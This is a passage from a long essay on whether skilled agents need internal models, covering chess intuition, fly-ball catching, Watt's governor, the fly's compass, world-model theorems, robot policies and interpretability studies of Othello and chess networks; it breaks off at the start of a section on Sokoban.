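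Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players, most of them good club players. For each of four positions, a player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four more minutes to choose the best one. Grandmasters rated the first moves 2.32 on average and the final moves 2.93, a gain of slightly under half a standard deviation. The gain was larger in tactical positions, from 2.22 to 3.11, than in strategic ones, from 2.41 to 2.75. Raab and colleagues nevertheless write that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Dreyfus could reply that his claim about experts doesn't cover most of these players, because they were merely competent or proficient.

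A much larger study suggests that the value of thinking depends on the position. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) chose two positions that had come up thousands of times on the website Lichess. They had a chess program search each position both one move and 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. In one position, both searches picked the same move, so calculating further had no benefit. In the other, the shallow search picked a bishop move, while the deep search found a queen move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

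Kuperwajs and colleagues then looked at about 25,000 moves people had made in these two positions, in games that ranged from one minute a player to 15 minutes or more. More time improved people's moves only in the position where calculation was useful. Strong players already chose quite good moves there in the fastest games, but they too did better with more time. The players had chosen how fast to play, so those in slow games may have differed from those in fast games in other ways. Two positions are also too few to represent chess in general.

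These studies show that strong players can play very well with hardly any time, but usually play better with more. Dreyfus was right about the first point, and he also allowed that experts deliberate in unfamiliar situations. But nearly every game of chess soon reaches a position the player has never seen before, so this exception covers much of chess, his own favourite example. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet argues that Dreyfus and Montero are both too extreme, because expert chess combines intuition with deliberate search. A player imagines a move, recognises something in the resulting position, and so knows which reply to imagine next.

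Even very fast play may include some conscious thought. Montero asked four strong players to think aloud during games in which each player had one minute in total, or a second and a half per move over 40 moves. The Brains Blog's *How Fast Can You Think?* reports that the players doubted beforehand whether the task was possible. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero concludes from this and another small study that players do deliberate consciously at this speed. Four players is a very small sample, and having to talk may have produced thoughts they would not otherwise have had. But the result casts doubt on an assumption behind most of this research, that a player with only a few seconds can't be thinking.

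### Unconscious representations

Even if grandmasters chose their best moves without conscious thought, unconscious representations, such as stored chunks, could still guide their choices. Beilock and colleagues also explain their results by stored knowledge. They think practice builds a control structure that runs a movement largely outside working memory, and that attention breaks the structure into separate steps, each of which can go wrong. This may be correct, but we can't determine from a golf ball's distance from its target whether such a structure represents the swing or merely produces it.

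In some games at the Monaco tournament, the grandmasters played blindfold at about the speed of the rapid games and made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves. This was not reliably more than the 6.85 they made when they could see the board, although a clear gap appeared at later editions of the tournament. A blindfold player can't use the world as its own model, as Brooks recommended, because she can't see the board. Something in her has to keep track of where the pieces are, and if it puts a bishop on the wrong square she may blunder, so it passes all three tests for a representation.

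Blindfold chess shows that rapid, expert play is compatible with a detailed internal record of the situation. The player may be conscious of much of this record, so blindfold chess is not a clear case of unconscious representation. When she can see the board, she needs such a record less, and researchers cannot tell from the timing of her moves whether she still has one. With chess-playing networks, they can look for such a record directly in the activations.

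## Which tasks can be done without an internal model

In many skills, unlike in blindfold chess, the information a person needs stays in view the whole time. These skills best support Brooks and Dreyfus. For example, a fielder may be able to get to the right place to catch a ball without working out where that place is, even though the task seems to require an internal model because he has to get there before the ball does.

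### Running to catch a fly ball

A baseball outfielder often has to run to catch a ball hit high into the air. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the traditional explanation of how he gets to the right place. On this account, he sees how fast and at what angle the ball leaves the bat, simulates its flight in his head, and runs to where he predicts it will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out a way to catch the ball without making this prediction.

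Suppose the ball is coming straight towards the fielder, and ignore air resistance and the height of his eyes. If the ball stays up for *T* seconds, its height *t* seconds after the hit is:

*y = gt(T − t) / 2*

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance from him is *v(T − t)*, where *v* is its horizontal speed. The tangent of his viewing angle, *α*, is the height divided by the distance, so *T − t* cancels:

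*tan α = gt / (2v)*

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate throughout the flight, even while the ball is falling. For a fielder in the wrong place, it doesn't. Take a ball that travels at 15 metres per second and stays up for 4 seconds, so that it lands 60 metres from the batter. The tangent of the viewing angle is then:

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 10 m too far in |
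|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

For a fielder at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows by about 0.33 every second. For the fielder who is too far in, it grows by 0.42, then 0.56, then 1.96, and the ball passes about 11 metres over his head. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains that if the rise speeds up, the ball will go over the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will drop in front of him.

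He can use this without ever making a diagnosis. He only has to run so that the tangent keeps rising steadily. Suppose he keeps it equal to *ct*, for any constant *c*. His distance from the ball is its height divided by the tangent:

*distance = g(T − t) / (2c)*

The horizontal distance between the fielder and the ball shrinks to zero at time *T*, when the ball comes down. If he starts 50 metres from the batter and the ball is in the air for 4 seconds, this distance has to fall by 12.5 metres every second. The ball travels 15 metres per second horizontally, so he backs away at 2.5 metres per second and has moved 10 metres when it lands. He doesn't need to know the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or where the ball will land.

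Researchers call this rule optical acceleration cancellation. To follow it, the fielder's visual system must respond to changes in how fast the tangent is rising. A signal for those changes might pass the three tests for a representation, but it isn't an internal model, because the fielder can't use it to work out where the ball is going.

### Virtual balls

It is hard to tell from ordinary fly balls whether people follow the rule, because a fielder who predicts the landing point takes much the same path. Fink, Foo and Warren distinguished the two strategies in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009) by changing a virtual ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the start of the flight would run to the wrong place, while one who followed the rule would respond to the change. The participants were eight university baseball players and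 four softball players, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010). Their movements fitted the rule rather than prediction. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite evidence that fielders also follow the rule for pop-ups, whose paths can look nothing like a parabola.

William Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding goes against models in which people carry the world's physical laws in their heads. The finding is evidence against the idea that fielders make one prediction and never revise it, but a fielder who kept updating his prediction would also have responded when the ball changed course.

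Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested a model of this second kind. The observer in their model estimates how long the ball will stay up from what he sees and two things he already knows. At the moment of launch, the estimate is:

*T = 2s α̇ / (gθ)*

Here *α̇* is how fast the viewing angle is growing, *θ* is how large the ball looks, *s* is its real diameter, and *g* is gravity. Someone who assumes Earth's gravity when gravity is 10% stronger will expect the ball to stay up about 10% too long. The optical rule doesn't include gravity, so the two accounts predict different paths when gravity changes.

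Eleven people wore headsets and ran to meet a virtual football that started 40 metres away. In some trials, the simulated gravity was 10% stronger or weaker than normal. The runners' paths changed with gravity in a way that the optical rule could not reproduce, even after Aguado and López-Moliner added adjustable parameters to it. The best-fitting model used a weighted average of Earth's gravity (about 19%) and the simulated gravity (the rest). The participants had apparently adapted to the simulated gravity, but not completely. If so, their estimate of the flight time passes all three tests for a representation, and it is part of a small internal model because they used it to work out where to go.

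The predictive model explained about 98% of the variation in running speed, only slightly more than the 94% to 96% explained by the optical rule. The set-up also favoured prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had landed. It always landed within 3 metres of where they had started, so nobody had to run far. Aguado and López-Moliner accept that their model and the optical rule are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, so the earlier results fit both.

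People may well predict a ball's path and continuously correct their movements at the same time. *Catching What We Can't See* reports signs of both when people used a computer mouse to intercept balls that stayed visible. They also mistimed balls that flew without gravity, as if they expected them to fall normally. A fielder also has to decide whether a ball is worth chasing. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people don't use the optical rule to make this judgement.

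The algebra is correct, so a robot that followed the rule would catch the ball without a model of its flight. It is less certain that people catch it that way.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that much of the mind might work like James Watt's governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and let in more steam.

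At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle *φ* from the vertical that depends on their length *l* and on how fast the spindle turns, *ω*, in radians per second:

*cos φ = g / (lω²)*

Arms 30 centimetres long that rotate once a second hang at about 34° from the vertical. If the spindle turns 10% faster, they rise to about 47°.

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with a computer that does the same job. The computer would measure the speed of the flywheel, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. The governor has no such steps. Van Gelder claimed that it has no representations either, and that it is wrong to say the angle of its arms represents the speed of the engine.

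Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the governor uses representations, and Bechtel answers them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. One is that engineers explain the governor without using the word "representation". Bechtel replies that they still describe how the arms register the speed and how the valve responds to the arms. Watt added the arms because the speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly. Van Gelder also argued that correlation isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that here the valve uses the correlation between the arms and the speed.

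Van Gelder also denies that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the speed, because the arms lag whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or partly wrong. Van Gelder's last argument, which he thought the deepest, is that speed and angle continually determine each other, and that this relationship is "much more subtle and complex" than representation. But a speedometer still represents a car's speed even though its reading affects how hard the driver presses the accelerator, which in turn affects the reading.

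Bechtel has the stronger argument here. By the three tests, the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed, the valve uses that information, and a rusty hinge would make the information wrong. The philosopher Anthony Chemero later asked what this description adds once the equations explain everything the governor does. This is Ramsey's objection about links in a causal chain, and for such a simple machine, the description may not add much.

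However, nobody in the dispute needs to say that the governor has an internal model. It can't predict the effect of a heavier load and responds only once the engine has begun to slow down. This is enough because the engine's speed acts on the arms all the time and the same correction always helps. The fielder's rule works under similar conditions, and it can't guide the fielder if the ball disappears behind a floodlight.

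### Absent things and abstract properties

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described the opposite kind of task in 1994, calling a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves something absent or abstract. A person planning next week's journey has to take account of streets she can't see and trains that haven't left yet. Someone asked to pick out the valuable things in a room can't rely on a simple visual signal, because a ring, a stamp and a painting may all be valuable but don't look alike.

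Clark and Toribio argued that a system needs an internal state to stand in for what its senses don't supply. Toto, a robot in Brooks's laboratory, fits this argument well because it could head for a landmark beyond the range of its sensors. So does Klein's fire commander, who imagined attaching a harness before he risked doing it.

Critics object that this argument assumes what it should prove, since a creature's past may have changed it so that it responds to something absent without having anything that stands in for it. Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans, partly supports them because it could head home without a map. But it followed fixed rules its designer had chosen for one building and one destination. A robot that can go to any room its owner names must have something inside it that differs according to the room. The argument is therefore stronger for flexible behaviour than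 for a single routine, however distant its goal.

### The fly's compass

Brooks thought researchers should match the abilities of insects before attempting human reasoning. Neuroscientists have since found what looks like an internal compass in the fruit fly.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a group of neurons in a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain whose activity gathers into a single bump. Researchers observe the bump by holding a fly in place under a microscope while it walks on a ball that turns under its feet. The fly's neurons contain a protein that glows when they are active. The bump moves around the doughnut when the fly turns and stays put when the fly stands still. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* explains that the bump follows the fly's turns even in darkness.

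In the dark, the fly has to keep track of its heading from its own movements. Other neurons signal how fast it is turning, and they push the bump around at a corresponding rate. The fly in effect adds up its turns:

*estimated heading = starting heading + sum of turns since then*

Small errors also add up. If the circuit registered 5% too little of each turn, the bump would be 180° off after ten full turns in the same direction. When the fly can see, landmarks correct the bump's position.

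*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* describes the standard explanation, a network called a ring attractor. Nearby neurons on the ring excite each other, while the network suppresses activity elsewhere, so a single bump of activity remains and can rest at any point. In Dreyfus's landscape of valleys, this attractor would be a circular moat where a ball can stop anywhere along the bottom. Dreyfus used attractors to explain skill without representation, but in the fly the ball's position represents the direction the animal is facing.

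Researchers had to interfere with the bump to find out whether the fly uses it. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons at a different point on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one died away, as the ring-attractor explanation predicts. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour. They waited until a fly was walking steadily in one direction, then used a chemical to activate neurons that shift the bump. Although the fly was still on course, it slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its original position.

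In an experiment published in 2018, Ysabel Giraldo, Michael Dickinson and colleagues silenced the compass neurons in flies. Normal flies can choose an angle to the sun and hold it, which would let them cross open country in a straight line. Flies without working compass neurons flew straight towards the sun instead. A mechanism like Watt's governor could steer a fly towards a light, because the fly only needs to keep the light in front of it. Holding any other course seems to require a record of which way the fly is facing and another of which way it wants to go.

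The bump passes all three tests, though it may be only a modest internal model. It represents a single angle, and Brooks's first robot, Allen, kept a comparable running total of its movements. The bump is not evidence that animals carry a complete map like Shakey's. But it does count against Brooks's claim that explicit representations get in the way of very simple intelligence, since it is explicit enough for researchers to read a fly's heading from an image of its brain.

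### Every good regulator

Examples can show that some creatures use internal models, but not that they have to. Two theorems are meant to prove the stronger claim. The older one is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which states that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state, the regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that their entropy is as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. If its response to a state varied, either the outcomes would vary more than necessary, or the choice of action would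 make no difference and would only complicate the regulator. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as a model of the system because each state has a corresponding action.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If someone bolts a steam engine's valve shut, the engine's speed is always zero. The bolt is an ideal regulator by this standard, because the outcome is perfectly predictable and the response is the simplest possible, the same in every state. Yet the bolt contains no information about the engine. The theorem also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the outcome. Even when a regulator's responses differ between states, one can't necessarily use them to predict what the system will do next.

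### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Conant and Ashby in *General agents contain world models*. They also prove a stronger result, which they present as an answer to Brooks. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. An agent could use these estimates to plan.

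They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent pursues the goals it is given, each of which is a series of sub-goals or a choice between two such series. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least *1 − δ* times the best possible chance. An agent with a *δ* of 0.1, for example, is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

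Richens and colleagues then show how to recover the world model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes, but the robot's owner doesn't know this figure.

1. The owner sets an either-or goal. The robot must push the door ten times, returning to the same position after each push, and the door must open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one option or the other.
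2. When *r* is 0, a capable robot chooses "more than 0", which is almost certain to succeed.
3. The owner raises *r* one step at a time. At 6, the robot still chooses "more than 6", because that has a 65% chance.
4. At 7, "more than 7" has only a 38% chance, so the robot switches to "at most 7".
5. For a perfect robot, a switch at this point means that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70, and the range would narrow to between 69.4% and 70.4%.
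6. The owner does the same for every state, action and possible result, and ends up with a complete model of the environment.

The owner never looks inside the robot. If the robot is imperfect, it may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. Where *P* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error is no larger than:

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For the door and a *δ* of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the robot can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 with 101, and 0.02 with 1,001. A robot with a *δ* of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one. If it could do this well on goals with 1,001 sub-goals, its behaviour would still reveal the probability to within about 0.07. Long tasks therefore require accurate knowledge even from a poor performer. Rare events are an exception. If the door jams once in 1,000 pushes, a robot with a *δ*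 of 0.1 that handles 101 sub-goals might behave as if it jammed five times as often.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the method reveals nothing about agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a robot wants the door open after a single action and can either push or pull. It needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether pushing worked 70% of the time or 90%, so an observer couldn't work out the probability from its choices. The theorem doesn't apply to the fielder's rule or Watt's governor for a related reason: each has one fixed goal and can't be given another.

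In practice, agents can be competent at most long goals but fail a few completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, choose partly at random, or are less general.

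This theorem is only limited evidence against Brooks. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be built without learning a world model, but they acknowledge having shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore covers the first of the three tests, information, but not use. In the cyclist's case, it shows that an outsider could work out what she knows from what she does, but not that something inside her stands for it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, even though looking up an action involves no prediction.

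No real system could store such a table for long tasks, because the number of possible histories grows too fast. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 10 billion ways to choose a state and an action five times in a row. A brain or a network has to compress the table, and a reusable model of the environment is an obvious way to do it, so there is good reason to expect general agents to have and use internal models. Finding out whether they do requires looking inside them, as neuroscientists did with the fly and other researchers have done with trained networks.

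### Robot policies

Many current robot policies are of the direct kind that Brooks questioned in 2025, in which a network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang raised the average success rate of one such network, OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

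Scores like this can exaggerate what a policy has learned. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several such networks on altered versions of the same tasks. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position cut success rates from about 95% to below 30%. Changing the instructions made little difference, because the networks largely ignored them. A policy that ignores its instructions has, in effect, one goal for each familiar scene. It is closer to Herbert than to the general agents of the theorem, and it can score well without having learned much about how the world works.

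Other policies write out intermediate steps. The company Physical Intelligence built π0.5 and tested it in 2025 by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in. When asked to clean a kitchen, the network writes a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it. Dreyfus thought experts act without holding a goal in mind, and the written step is close to such a goal. But when the company compared versions of the system, the second best had trained on written steps and wrote none while it worked, so most of the benefit seems to have come from learning how tasks divide into steps. The written steps are also not an internal model by themselves, because they name the next action without predicting its result.

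A third approach gives the robot a model that makes such predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for quite different things, including programs that generate video and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is a world model that a robot can use to plan. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It predicts how a movement would change what the camera sees, in a compressed form that leaves out most of the detail. The robot is given a picture of the desired result and compares it with the predicted results of many possible series of movements. It then carries out the first movement of the best series,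 looks again, and makes a new plan.

Meta's researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that maps images directly to movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The comparison is inconclusive, because Octo dated from 2024 and stronger direct policies already existed. The researchers also gave both systems pictures of the intermediate stages, so the planner did not have to work out that the cup must be grasped before it is moved. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, four times as long as the fly ball in the example stays in the air.

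## What trained networks turn out to contain

V-JEPA 2, the system that planned the robot arms' movements, has an internal model because its engineers trained it to predict. Most networks have no part that anyone designed as a model, so researchers have to look inside them to find out whether one formed during training.

Dreyfus used neural networks to explain how people could learn a skill without storing rules or past cases, and he took this to support his view that skill needs no representations. Brooks thought representations would not arise in networks by themselves, and in 1991 he wrote that they exist only in the mind of an observer. At the time, researchers had examined only very small networks. They have since examined far larger ones, and much of what they have found counts against both men's views.

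### Probes and interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that plays a board game represents the disc on a certain tile. She runs the network on thousands of games, records its activations, and trains a probe to name the disc from the activations alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c*

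Here the *a*'s are the network's activations, and the *w*'s and *c* are numbers the probe learns. If the probe does well on new games, the activations carry information about the disc.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The list of moves in a game determines which discs are on the board, so anything that preserves the list carries all the information about the board, as measured by mutual information. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and train the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input for comparison. If the probe does much better on the trained network, that network has put the information into a form that is easy to read.

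A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, a researcher can change the activations so that the probe reports a black disc instead of a white one, then check whether the network behaves as it should if the disc were black. If it does, the network uses the information and makes the mistakes we would expect from a false record. An intervention can therefore cover both the use test and the error test.

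### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each tile.

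In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the network had to predict a legal next move. Its "words" were 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each playable tile. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the tiles form a grid. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the network had not simply memorised games.

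Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% of tiles at best, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

They intervened by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe classified one tile as holding a different disc. If a row has a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty tile, and it is black's turn, black can legally play on the empty tile because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row, so a network that uses its record of the board should stop predicting the move unless it is legal for another reason.

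Li and colleagues did this in 1,000 positions. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right answers for these boards from games it had seen.

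This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. Its activations carry information about the discs, it uses that information to predict moves, and its predictions go wrong in predictable ways when the activations misrepresent the board. It formed these representations even though it learned from examples alone, as Dreyfus's networks did.

#### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained them to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and the probes identified 99.6% of tiles correctly.

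A little algebra shows why the wording matters. Let *owner* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *turn* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then:

*colour = owner × turn*

The product is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them. If it treats "mine" as black, it is right on black's turns and wrong on white's. It can still detect empty tiles, which make up about half the board on average over a whole game. If it classified all of these correctly and half of the rest, its accuracy would be about 75%, which is the best that linear probes for colour achieved.

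The discovery also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues edited the board with a single addition at each layer:

*new activations = old activations + αv*

Here *v* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in the network's activations, and *α* sets the size of the change. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

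Brooks had a point about observers, since black and white were the researchers' categories and the network used different ones. But the researchers could discover the network's categories, and the edits confirmed them by changing its predictions. A representation that existed only in the researchers' minds could not have had that effect. Negative results also call for caution, because a probe can fail when researchers test for the wrong categories.

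Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal record of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game most empty tiles are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to find them. The internal board still had an effect in late positions, where editing it reduced errors from about 2 to 0.11. The network seems to use both this record and shortcuts.

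Later work suggests that the result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that was given no labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The features were also very similar across models. This strengthens the evidence that such models carry information about the board, though matching features does not test whether the models use it.

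### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Othello-GPT could not see the board, so it had to keep track of the board's state. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested something similar in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, using simulated robots in copies of real houses. The robots had no vision or sense of touch. Their only inputs were their position relative to the starting point, the direction they faced, and the location of the goal. Unlike Brooks's Allen, they did not have to add up their own movements, because the simulator did that. Training rewarded them for getting closer to the goal, and nothing in the network was designed to store a map.

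In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their routes scored 63% for efficiency, on a measure where the shortest possible route scores 100% and a failure scores 0%. Wijmans and colleagues compared the agents with one that followed a hand-written rule Brooks might have liked: head for the goal, and if you hit a wall, follow it until you can head for the goal again. The rule-following agent always reached the goal but scored only 46% for efficiency, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

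The agents depended on memory. They almost never succeeded when Wijmans and colleagues limited them to the latest observation, and their performance kept improving with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe could detect from their activations, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision.

To find out what else was in the memory, the researchers copied it from an agent that had reached the goal into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts that avoided the first one's detours, and its efficiency was 85%. That was 13 percentage points higher than in the fairest comparisons, where the second agent started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network. The transplant helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so the memory was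 not just a list of moves to repeat.

A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the memory. On average, the predicted and actual open floor overlapped on 32.5% of the area that either one covered, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. This is a rough map at best, and the network that drew it had also learned what houses usually look like. The transplant is better evidence, but Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use the memory. Its shortcuts therefore show that the memory contained the layout in a usable form, but not that the first agent used it as a map.

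When the researchers gave agents a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map in the agents' memory. These agents find the goal about as often as blind ones and take shorter routes. Brooks would have predicted this, since an agent that can look at the room has less need to remember it. But this negative result comes from one kind of probe, and the Othello experiments show how misleading such results can be.

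### Chess concepts and look-ahead

Chess networks receive the whole board as input, so finding the board in their activations would show little. Researchers have instead looked for things the input doesn't directly contain.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to search its network for concepts from human chess theory, ranging from whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, to how safe the king is. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, so the network had computed information about them.

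The researchers also repeated the probes throughout training. At first, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. Another training run developed in much the same way, though neither run simply repeated the history of human chess.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation, so their study shows that these concepts pass the information test but not that they pass the use test. The concepts they probed for also came from people. AlphaZero has some that people lack, which *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) studied with four grandmasters.

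Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also tested use. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but they switched off the search, leaving only the network, which immediately outputs a move for a given position. The network alone still plays online at a rating above 2600. It seems close to Dreyfus's grandmaster, who sees the best move without calculating.

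In one of their puzzles, white wins by sacrificing a knight on g6. Black's pawn has to take it, and white's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network has separate activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which means replacing some of the activations with those the network produces for a slightly different position. They did so in about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not:

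- They replaced the activations for the square where the player's *next* move would land. In the tenth layer this typically cut the chance of the right first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the other squares, leaving out the two with an obvious role, had an effect of only about 50% to 37%.
- They found a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, cut the chance from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
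- A simple probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, it managed 15%.

This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles in which looking ahead should matter, and they followed only the best line of play. Dreyfus could also reply that the sacrifice and the mate belong to one familiar pattern, like a chunk in a master's memory. The training also especially favored look-ahead, because the network learned to imitate moves that an earlier version had chosen by searching.

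Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. These findings make the reply about patterns harder to defend.

But a network can find the right move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a worse one. Some of the discarded moves led to checkmate on the player's next turn. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

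The lost solutions were mostly sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play, so they altered the activations to weaken it. This recovered 72% of the lost solutions. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move above the one after the network's chosen move in 97% of these puzzles. A skilled system can therefore represent the solution to a problem, give it some weight, and still act on a habit.

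### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. Planning ahead helps in Sokoban, unlike in Kirsh's jigsaw.

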